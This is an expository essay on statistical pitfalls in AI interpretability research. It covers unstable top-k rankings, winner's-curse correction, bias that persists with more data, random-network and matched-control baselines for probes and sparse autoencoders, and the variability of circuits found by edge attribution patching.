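Most of the genes that entered or left the top 70 between subsets were probably truly correlated with survival. Across all 96 patients, 1,234 genes correlated with survival, at a threshold where about one in ten should be a false positive. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and sampling error with 77 patients was about 0.1, far more than the typical difference between genes next to each other in the ranking. Even genes ranked around 1,000th therefore had some chance of reaching the top 70 in another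 subset.

Seven other groups of 70 genes, all from further down the ranking, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did. The test set had only 19 patients, so this alone is weak evidence that the genes were interchangeable. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, supports the idea with a larger dataset of 1,372 breast cancer samples pooled from eight datasets. Gene lists derived from 600 samples each shared only about 17% of their genes on average, but even with 300 samples, the predictions from different lists agreed in up to 95% of cases.

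Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. Their method estimates how much the true correlations vary, just as the researcher could estimate τ² from her 100 heads, and then calculates how often noise would push genes into or out of the list. Zuk and colleagues show that membership of a top list is much more sensitive to noise than the order of an average pair of candidates, because a small change in score can move a candidate across the cutoff.

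The calculation assumes that the true correlations follow a normal distribution. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List for Prediction*, simulated 20,000 genes of which only 100 mattered, all equally. The sample correlations still looked normal, so the usual visual check would have missed that the assumption was false, and the method overestimated how many samples the list needed. A list needs fewer samples to settle when a clear gap separates the candidates that matter from those that don't.

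Kim's data suggest that the number of samples needed for breast cancer is still high. The overlap grew roughly in proportion to the sample size, and if that continued, it would reach half at about 1,800 samples. That is fewer than several thousand, but far more than the original studies had.

### Certifying the top of a ranking

A ranking may be stable in some positions and not in others, so it helps to test the positions that matter. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) does this for feature importance scores, which measure how much each input to a model, such as a person's age or income, contributes to its predictions. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for computing these scores, rely on random sampling, so running either one twice can put different features at the top.

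Their procedure first tests whether the top-scoring feature has the highest true score, correcting for the fact that it was selected for scoring highest. When the runner-up is its closest rival, this reduces to an ordinary two-sided test of the gap between the two. If the top feature passes, the procedure compares the second feature with everything below it, and continues down the ranking until a feature fails. To verify only which features are in the top K, regardless of order, it compares each of them with every feature outside the group.

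These tests are hard to pass near the top of a ranking. With 20 prompts and independent errors, the researcher's first head would have to lead the second by at least 0.52 standard deviations to pass at a 10% error rate. If no heads had any effect, the average lead would be about 0.08. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Goldwasser and Hooker could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions they examined, at a 5% error rate.

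When a test fails, the obvious remedy is to draw more samples and test again until it passes, but this is optional stopping and inflates the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP keeps all the data and replaces the ordinary test with a sequential one, which certifies an order only when a likelihood ratio in its favour passes a threshold. StableSHAP discards the data for the two features it could not separate and collects a new batch for each, using the estimated gap to decide how large the batch should be:

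new sample size = (z / gap)² × (variance of first + variance of second)

Here z is the cutoff for the test, 1.645 at a 10% error rate. For two heads with standard deviations of 1, a gap of 0.20 requires about 135 prompts per head and a gap of 0.05 requires about 2,160. If the true gap equals the estimate, a batch of this size has about an even chance of passing the test, so Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin, for example 10%. StableSHAP uses most of its samples on features near the top whose scores are close, and few on features that lead by a wide margin.

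They tested both algorithms on five datasets, running each 50 times on 30 inputs. StableSHAP made mistakes in at most 10% of runs on any input when the permitted error rate was 10%, and in at most 20% when it was 20%. SPRT-SHAP made fewer mistakes but took much longer to reach a result. It certified which features were in the top five at both error rates on every dataset, but certified their order in only one of those ten cases.

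Near-ties are a weak point for both algorithms. StableSHAP's new batches are independent of the old ones, but each new test adds another chance of a false positive. If two features are exactly tied, five independent tests at the 10% level have about a 41% chance of producing at least one false ordering. SPRT-SHAP uses a ratio that compares the best-fitting scores on either side of a tie, and noise will eventually push such a ratio past any fixed threshold. The same thing happens when a researcher compares zero with whatever effect fits best so far. Capping the number of samples limits both problems. The researcher could also decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie.

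### Correcting the effects at the top

Even after a ranking is certified, the winner's curse still inflates the estimates for the top candidates, and the inflation varies greatly between them. In *The projack*, Zhou and Wright (2015) give the example of ten genetic markers for psoriasis, picked from 480,000 candidates in an initial study of 2,750 people. All ten had weaker associations in a follow-up of 10,000 people.

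The leading marker (z-score 15.3) had an odds ratio of 2.79 at first and 2.64 in the follow-up, a fall of about 5% on the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses. Another marker (z-score 5.1) fell from 1.35 to 1.13, or about 59% on the same scale. Chance contributed little to the leading marker's rank because it was so far ahead of the others.

Zhou and Wright's method, the projack, estimates the inflation without a follow-up study. To apply it to her heads, the researcher would split her 20 prompts at random into five groups of four, set one group aside, and rank the heads on the other 16 prompts. She would then check how the first-ranked head did on the four prompts she set aside, how the second-ranked head did, and so on down the list.

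The ranking did not use those four prompts, so their results do not favour whichever head came first. She repeats this with each group set aside in turn, then with many other random splits, and averages the results for each position in the ranking. Because a different head may come first each time, the average for first place estimates the true effect of whichever head tends to win, which may differ from the true effect of the head that won on all 20 prompts.

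Setting aside one prompt at a time would make the ranking almost as accurate as the full one, but the estimates would vary a lot. Zhou and Wright recommend five to ten groups as a compromise. This introduces a small bias, because a ranking based on 16 prompts is slightly worse than one based on 20. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.22, the top-scoring head of 100 on 20 prompts scores 0.79 on average and has a true effect of about 0.39. The projack estimate with five groups would average about 0.36, or zero if no head had any effect.

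In simulations with 100 candidates and 50 samples, the corrected estimates were nearly unbiased whether the candidates had no effects, a few large ones or a continuous spread. Unlike the shrinkage estimator, the projack needs no prior. It leaves the estimate for a true outlier almost unchanged because the outlier ranks first on nearly every split. Zhou and Wright consider it useful with as few as 10 samples if the data are not highly skewed.

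The method still depends on the prompts being independent. If the researcher's 20 prompts were four sentences in five versions each, almost every split would put versions of the same sentence on both sides. The prompts she set aside would then share the chance features that had put the head first.

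## When does a spurious effect survive more data?

An artefact can pass every check described so far, including fresh data, confidence sequences and certified rankings, because it does not come from sampling error.

### Constant bias

Suppose the researcher's top head has no effect, but the bug mentioned earlier, which wipes part of a neighbouring head's output, lowers the logit difference by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Call this bias b. The measured effect across prompts then averages δ + b, so as she adds prompts the estimate converges on δ + b instead of δ. The expected z-score is

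expected z = √n × (δ + b)

With no true effect (δ = 0) and a bias of b = 0.28 from the bug, the expected test statistic is 1.25 at 20 prompts, 4.0 at 200 and 12.5 at 2,000. A head with a true effect of 0.28 and no bug would give the same figures. If the two effects also vary in the same way from prompt to prompt, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 at every sample size. After 2,000 prompts the researcher can rule out chance, because δ + b is clearly not zero, but she still can't tell how much of that sum is bias.

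A small bias does more harm in a large sample than in a small one. The next table gives an example in which the head has no effect and the bias is 0.05.

| Prompts | Standard error | Expected z-score | Chance that an ordinary 95% interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.1% |

With 20 prompts, sampling error is much larger than the bias, but with 10,000 the researcher would almost certainly report an effect that does not exist. A stricter cutoff or a confidence sequence only delays that false report, because both account for sampling error but not bias.

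The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, worked out how much a large sample is worth when some items are likelier to enter it than others. For any sample from a finite population,

sample mean − population mean = r × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation across the population, and r is the correlation between an item's value and whether it is in the sample. Random sampling keeps r very close to zero in a large population, but other ways of collecting data usually don't.

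Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even a correlation this small would produce an error of 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × √99 × 0.5) in a sample of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters. That error is about 75 times the usual standard error for a sample of that size, which is 0.03 points. Meng calculated that a simple random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate.

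The researcher has the same problem if she keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly and the head matters more on those prompts. As she adds prompts chosen this way, f and r rise together and their effects cancel, so the bias stays constant. Her estimate would be accurate for prompts the model gets right but too high for prompts in general. Meng's formula covers only errors from how items are selected, so it doesn't cover the bug in her code, which would distort the result even if she tested every prompt in the population.

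### Dependent prompts

Prompts that share a template can make a chance effect last almost as long as an artefact. The design effect measures how much information this dependence costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the head's effects on two prompts from the same template. Put another way, ρ is the share of the variation that lies between templates. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. The earlier example of four sentences in five versions each was the extreme case, with ρ = 1, a design effect of 5 and an effective sample size of 4.

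Suppose the researcher has 10 templates and ρ is 0.3. With 200 prompts, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so she has the equivalent of 30 independent prompts. The table shows what she gains by adding prompts or templates.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
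| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |

With 10 templates, 800 extra prompts add about as much information as three independent prompts. The effective sample size cannot exceed 33.3, the number of templates divided by ρ, no matter how many prompts she adds.

If she ignores the dependence and divides by √n, her standard error is too small by a factor of 2.6 at 200 prompts and 5.5 at 1,000. A head whose average effect across all possible templates is zero would pass the 1.96 cutoff about 45% of the time with 200 prompts and 72% of the time with 1,000. Her false positive rate rises as she adds data, but it would stay at 5% if the prompts were independent.

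This happens because the estimate settles on the head's average effect for her 10 templates. That average typically lies about 0.17 standard deviations from the average for all templates, and only new templates can bring it closer. Different templates for the same task can activate different circuits, so the variation between them may be large. She can guard against this by averaging the effect within each template and treating the 10 averages as her data. The z-score threshold then rises from 1.96 to about 2.26, because 10 averages give only a rough estimate of how much templates vary.

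### When the added prompts are of a different kind

Adding new kinds of prompt can cause the opposite mistake, making a real effect look like chance. Suppose the head from the earlier example, which helps with facts but not arithmetic, has a true effect of 0.50 on factual questions. The researcher starts with 40 factual questions and gets an estimate of 0.50 (z = 3.2). She then adds 120 arithmetic problems, and the cumulative estimate falls to 0.125 (z = 1.6).

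If the head had no effect on anything and the first 40 prompts showed one only by chance, the updating formula would predict the same fall. So she can't tell from the curve whether the effect is spurious or real but limited in scope.

She can find out by running, say, 80 fresh factual questions and 80 fresh arithmetic problems, and estimating the effect separately for each, with a standard error of 0.11. Fresh factual questions are better than the original ones because the winner's curse may have inflated the original estimate. If the first result was luck, both new estimates should be near zero. If the head helps only with facts, the factual estimate should be near 0.50 and the arithmetic one near zero.

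The researcher should test the gap between the two estimates, which has a standard error of 0.16. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.18 would have z-scores of 2.2 and 1.6, so only the first would be significant, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.07. She should also choose the sources before she looks at the results. If she divides her prompts in enough ways afterwards, some group will seem to show a strong effect.

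*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used text formatted as chat to find a "refusal" feature in a model. The feature was a direction in the model's internal activity associated with declining requests. It did not generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. Someone who pooled the two kinds of text could easily have mistaken this chat-specific feature for noise.

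Changing the source can also expose a confound. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a neuron makes a model choose a masculine word when it translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to either property. More sentences of the same kind will fit both explanations equally well. A sentence about a man who is not a doctor would help separate them.

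In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) break down their results by source. They tried to stop language models from reproducing personal data learned in training, and tested each intervention on 450 prompts, with 50 invented patients in each of nine templates. Their most convincing intervention lowered the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a patient's name by 1.06 on average. The fall was about 1.35 in the template with the strongest effect, 1.14 in a Korean template, 0.67 in one that used the JSON data format and 0.62 in a narrative sentence.

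A researcher who started with the strongest template and then added the JSON and narrative ones would see the average fall by about a third. But the effect appears in all nine templates, and even if they count as only nine independent items, the average is about 12 standard errors from zero.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper uses "dead salmon" for a case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

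In their first demonstration, Méloux and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, with its learned weights replaced by random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated its internal activity with whether each review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. These are ordinary chance effects, and the researchers expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove them.

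A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a sentence's sentiment from the network's activity, also did better than guessing. Adding more sentences would probably not change that, because words such as "terrible" carry information about sentiment, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. The probe can therefore succeed even though the network has learned nothing.

Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a claim about what a network has learned. Méloux and colleagues compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomized versions of that network, in a test similar to a permutation test.

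| What the probe predicts | Network and data | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer does better, with large effects | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Large effects | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | z of about 100 before the first layer | z of about 25 by the final layers |

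In the geography test, the randomized networks kept their learned embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer processes it. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

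The sentiment result is weaker evidence, because BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though it failed to beat the random networks. Its advantage over them grew in the later layers, and more sentences might make that advantage clear. More sentences would also make both the trained and random networks look even more impressive compared with guessing.

Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They say that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limited-capacity probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case.

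### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have prompted a similar debate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which dictionary entries are active, and its decoder stores each entry's direction. Researchers hope each entry, or feature, represents a single concept the model uses.

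In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings", across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomizing the models.

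In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, had replied to the work. According to this second-hand account, the results are valid but partly due to the automated system that described and scored the features. If so, the scoring introduces its own artefact, and scoring more features the same way would reproduce it.

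In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words), so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the results.

They built three baselines. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and the second did the same to the encoder. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder learn but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The table shows their main comparison between the best-matching baselines and fully trained autoencoders.

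| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is less random than its name suggests because its decoder has a lot of room to learn. A direction at the 0.8 limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

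The fully frozen baselines did worse on some measures, reproducing about 0.6 of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on editing. But in one comparison of concept detection, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. These matches come from the random directions and depend little on which texts the researchers sampled, so a feature that happens to track sentiment on one set of reviews should keep tracking it on the next.

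Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

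*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 and a soft-frozen one by a factor of 1.19 (p = 0.02) in an ablation-based evaluation. The size of the advantage over the soft-frozen dictionary depends on how tightly that baseline is frozen. The paper also warns that testing a feature at only one position in a text cannot distinguish a stable effect from a coincidence of which word the researcher chose.

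### Matched random controls

Lee, Lee and colleagues' study of personal data shows that an effect can pass a test on fresh data and still fail against a control. They trained sparse autoencoders on three language models and looked for features they could suppress to make a model less likely to reproduce a patient's name, ID, phone number or email address. They had 36 cases, one for each combination of model, layer (three per model) and type of data. In each case they picked the feature that worked best on 10 patients and tested it on 50 others, which removes the winner's curse.

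Seventeen of the 36 interventions seemed to work by the usual standard, a fall in the log-probability of the personal data. Lee, Lee and colleagues then pushed the model's activity equally far in a random direction at the same positions in the text. The random push had a larger effect than the chosen feature in eight of the 17 cases.

An intervention counted as successful only if its effect reached a minimum size and was at least five times that of the random push, both on log-probability and on how far the personal data fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Only one of the 36 interventions passed. Lowering the required ratio from five to two raised the number to three, so the result does not depend much on the threshold.

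The clearest failure was the feature for names at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the log-probability by 2.8, while random directions lowered it by 7.5. The random directions had the larger effect for all 50 patients and in 439 of the 450 prompts. Testing more patients would only have confirmed that the feature reliably has an effect.

A random direction might do unusual damage because it pushes the model into a state it would never normally reach. Lee, Lee and colleagues checked this for four features by using the directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder as controls. For the Gemma feature, all 20 had a stronger effect than the chosen one. A feature for names at layer 8 of a Llama model had 2.3 times the effect of the fully random directions, but 14 of the 20 other features had a stronger effect than it did. Whether it looked specific to names therefore depended on the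 choice of control.

The one intervention that passed, on names at layer 16 of the same Llama model, lowered the log-probability by 1.06, compared with an average of 0.007 for the 20 other features. It barely changed the model's accuracy on three sets of exam-style questions, whereas intervening on the Gemma feature and on a weakly selective feature in a third model lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 percentage points. This suggests that those two interventions suppressed names partly by damaging the models in general.

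The researcher with 100 heads can use the same approach by ablating comparable control heads with the same code, since the bug should affect them too. Her top head's estimate converges on δ + b and the controls' estimate on their own effect plus b, so subtracting the second from the first removes b. This removes only bias that the head and its controls share equally, so a bug specific to the top head would remain in the difference.

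Redundancy inside a network can mislead a researcher even when her code and controls are sound. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies a yes-or-no input to two parts, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. Ablating one part leaves the answer unchanged because the other still works, so an ablation study would measure zero effect for each, however many prompts it used. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's answers would also mislead her, since either part alone reproduces them all.

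A different intervention shows that both A and B matter. If she forces A on when the input is no, the network answers yes, which it could not do if only B mattered. Forcing B on likewise rules out that only A matters. In a large language model, though, she would not know in advance which parts back each other up, and Méloux and colleagues consider it an open problem to find interventions that would reveal this.

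## How stable are interpretability results when the data changes?

Interpretability researchers often rank heads by their effects as a first step toward finding a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. They usually find circuits by scoring every connection on a set of prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones, so a circuit has the same weaknesses as any other ranking made from limited data.

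### How circuit discovery works

Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, such as attention heads, and each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges under this scheme.

Each clean prompt is paired with a corrupted one. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a clean prompt might be "Then, Alice and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Alice". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Bob" with "Carol", so the sentence no longer implies that the answer is "Alice". To score an edge, the researcher patches it, which means running the model on the clean prompt but giving that one edge the value it would have on the corrupted prompt.

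score of an edge on one prompt = output with the edge patched − output on the clean prompt

The output here is a single number, such as the logit difference between "Alice" and "Bob". If patching an edge makes that difference much smaller, the edge probably carries information the task needs.

Exact scoring takes two runs of the model for every edge on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 small would need about 65 million runs, so most researchers approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the edge's value changes:

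approximate score = change in the edge's value × gradient of the output

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge for a prompt with three passes through the network, but it is accurate only if the gradient stays about the same between the clean and corrupted values. A slower version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

The researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompts, keeps the edges with the largest averages, and removes any that don't connect to the model's output. She can check the resulting circuit by patching all the other edges at once and seeing whether the model still gives the same answers.

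### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

An edge's average score changes gradually as the prompts change, but the edge is either in the circuit or out of it. Suppose the cut-off falls between two edges with average scores of 0.101 and 0.099. A new set of prompts that lowers the first score and raises the second by more than 0.001 each will swap them. When only a few dozen edges are selected from thousands, many are likely to be that close to the cut-off.

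The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical ones. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

Suppose the researcher with 100 heads keeps the ten with the highest estimates and calls them her circuit. She could test its stability by collecting two fresh sets of prompts and comparing the top ten heads from each. Or she could use the bootstrap, drawing two samples with replacement from her existing prompts, each as large as the original set, and comparing their top tens. The table shows roughly how much agreement she should expect if true effects are normally distributed and sampling errors are independent.

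| Standard deviation of true effects | Prompts | Heads shared, fresh sets | Jaccard index, fresh sets | Jaccard index, bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.22 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.22 | 80 | 5.6 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.22 | 200 | 7.0 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.22 | 2,000 | 9.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The top-ten lists from two fresh sets of 20 prompts share only about three heads, even though the heads really do differ in their effects. With 2,000 prompts per set, the lists share nine. If no head has any effect, the index for fresh sets stays at 0.05 no matter how many prompts she collects. A rise in agreement as the sample grows is therefore better evidence of a real ranking than the level of agreement at any one sample size.

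The bootstrap makes a small sample look more stable than it is, because two bootstrap samples drawn from the same prompts share those prompts' sampling error. Estimates from two fresh sets of prompts correlate at their reliability, R, while estimates from two bootstrap samples correlate at 1/(2 − R). For pure noise (R = 0), the correlation is 0 between fresh sets and 0.5 between bootstrap samples. If she bootstraps her 20 prompts and gets an index of 0.28, that is only a little above the 0.19 expected from pure noise.

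### Circuits from 100 resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three of the four researchers behind the dead-salmon paper, have also tested how much circuits vary in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta. Meta had trained one of the two versions to follow instructions.

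They used three standard tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In greater-than, it has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first.

They first measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was often around 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for EAP scores, so the approximation adds variation. Because exact scoring is so slow, they could make this comparison only for GPT-2 small, on two of the tasks.

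Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's causal effect is volatile, which is true of single prompts, but the average over many prompts can still be precise. A coefficient of variation of 0.5 equals an effect size of 2 standard deviations, more than three times the 0.56 of the researcher's top head. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean. That error would leave little doubt that the edge matters, but it could easily determine which of two similar edges makes the cut-off.

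They then created 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task and ran the whole discovery procedure on each one with EAP-IG. For comparison, they tried new datasets of the same general kind and paraphrased versions of the prompts. The next table shows the results, where circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | Mean Jaccard index, matched comparison |
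|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 |

The last column averages only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover. This restriction is needed because the paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, where circuits were unusually stable under the bootstrap.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report for the bootstrap, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, with a score of 1.00, and its circuit has a single edge. The other seven range from 0.33 to 0.69.

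The threshold is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Llama's circuits for indirect object identification often had about seven edges. If two seven-edge circuits each have one edge the other lacks, they share six of eight distinct edges and score 0.75, which fails. Two 100-edge circuits could each have 11 edges the other lacks and still pass.

Many of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. Under the bootstrap, they disagreed with the full model on 66% to 69% of indirect object prompts and 75% to 80% of subject-verb prompts. Their instability may therefore be weak evidence about circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. GPT-2 small on indirect object identification is a fairer test because its circuit error was 11%. Its mean Jaccard index was 0.67.

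Circuits also changed when the data stayed the same and only the method varied. For the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama, seven versions of the procedure gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges. One with 10 edges and another with 28 shared only three edges, yet they did about equally well on the usual check, with each giving a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts.

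Some edges recurred often, though. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using many combinations of settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge appeared in 92%. Because the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, it can fall sharply even when the most important edges remain, and the researchers acknowledge that it might miss a stable core.

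The study tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly rigid rules, so circuits might behave differently in open-ended reasoning. It also doesn't establish how much of the instability would disappear with more data. Some may be sampling error, and some may arise because several different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out.

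### Why resampling is a different test from adding data

A bootstrap dataset has the same number of prompts as the original, so it shows how much a circuit varies at that sample size. It can't show whether the circuit would stabilize with ten times as many prompts. In the example with 100 heads, the Jaccard index rises from 0.28 at 20 prompts to 0.82 at 2,000, even though the model and its true effects are the same. A low index is a good reason not to trust a circuit's exact membership yet, but weak evidence that the model has no consistent circuit.

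The comparison between the bootstrap and the other two tests is also hard to interpret. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But sampling noise affects new datasets too. Circuits should agree less across new datasets of the same size and source as the original than across bootstrap samples, because new datasets don't share the original's sampling error. The study found the opposite, with agreement of 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets in the matched comparison.

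For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the mean circuit error was 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Resampling the same prompts is unlikely to cause a gap that large, so the new datasets probably also differed from the original in size or content. The figures of 0.561 and 0.790 therefore do not show that resampling matters more than new or reworded prompts.

### Separate samples and a different way of scoring

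A later study is closer to a test on fresh data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) started with about 10,000 prompts for each task and drew four samples of 1,000. They found a circuit from each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. Even if they drew each sample independently from the full set, two samples would share only about 100 prompts, so the circuits have much less sampling noise in common than bootstrap circuits do.

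They wanted to know whether a better score would make circuits more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, splits the path from the corrupted input to the clean one into small steps and pairs each gradient with the change that happens in that step:

EAP-IG score = total change in the edge's value × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over all steps of (gradient at that step × change in the edge's value during that step)

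The two scores differ when an edge's value changes unevenly along the path. Wu and colleagues give an artificial example with two edges, where the first changes the output by 2/3 and the second by 1. The first edge's value changes fastest over a part of the path where the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG counts that change anyway and scores the first edge about 11% higher than the second. CEAP scores both edges at their true contributions, 2/3 and 1.

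They prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. Real networks combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof gives reason to expect better rankings but doesn't guarantee them.

Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG across the same three tasks and four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models). Wu and colleagues plot the gain as curves, which vary by template and circuit size. The gain suggests that at least some of the instability in earlier work came from the scoring method and would have appeared even with perfectly chosen prompts.

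However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. A method can be stable without being right. For example, one that returned the same edges for every task would have a Jaccard index of 1. A stability figure is therefore useful only alongside a check that the circuit does the task.

### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues compared samples within one template at a time because they had found that the template affects the circuit. To show this, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from many templates for the same task.

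For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the single-prompt scores can't easily explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups too.

The split was less sharp in other cases. In the greater-than task, with prompts grouped by the tens digit of the starting year, GPT-2 small's circuits changed gradually from one digit to the next. In a set of small models trained on computer code, the average overlap index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model and task. For two circuits of equal size, this means sharing about 35% to 62% of their edges. That is much more than chance would produce, because these circuits contained about 5.2% of all edges, and two random circuits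 of that size would have an index of only about 0.03.

Some of those models were sparse, which means their developers had forced most of the weights to zero, hoping to get simpler circuits. Wu and colleagues checked whether this made a model use a single circuit for all templates. In one series of models, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the models became sparser. But the overlap between unrelated tasks rose too, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

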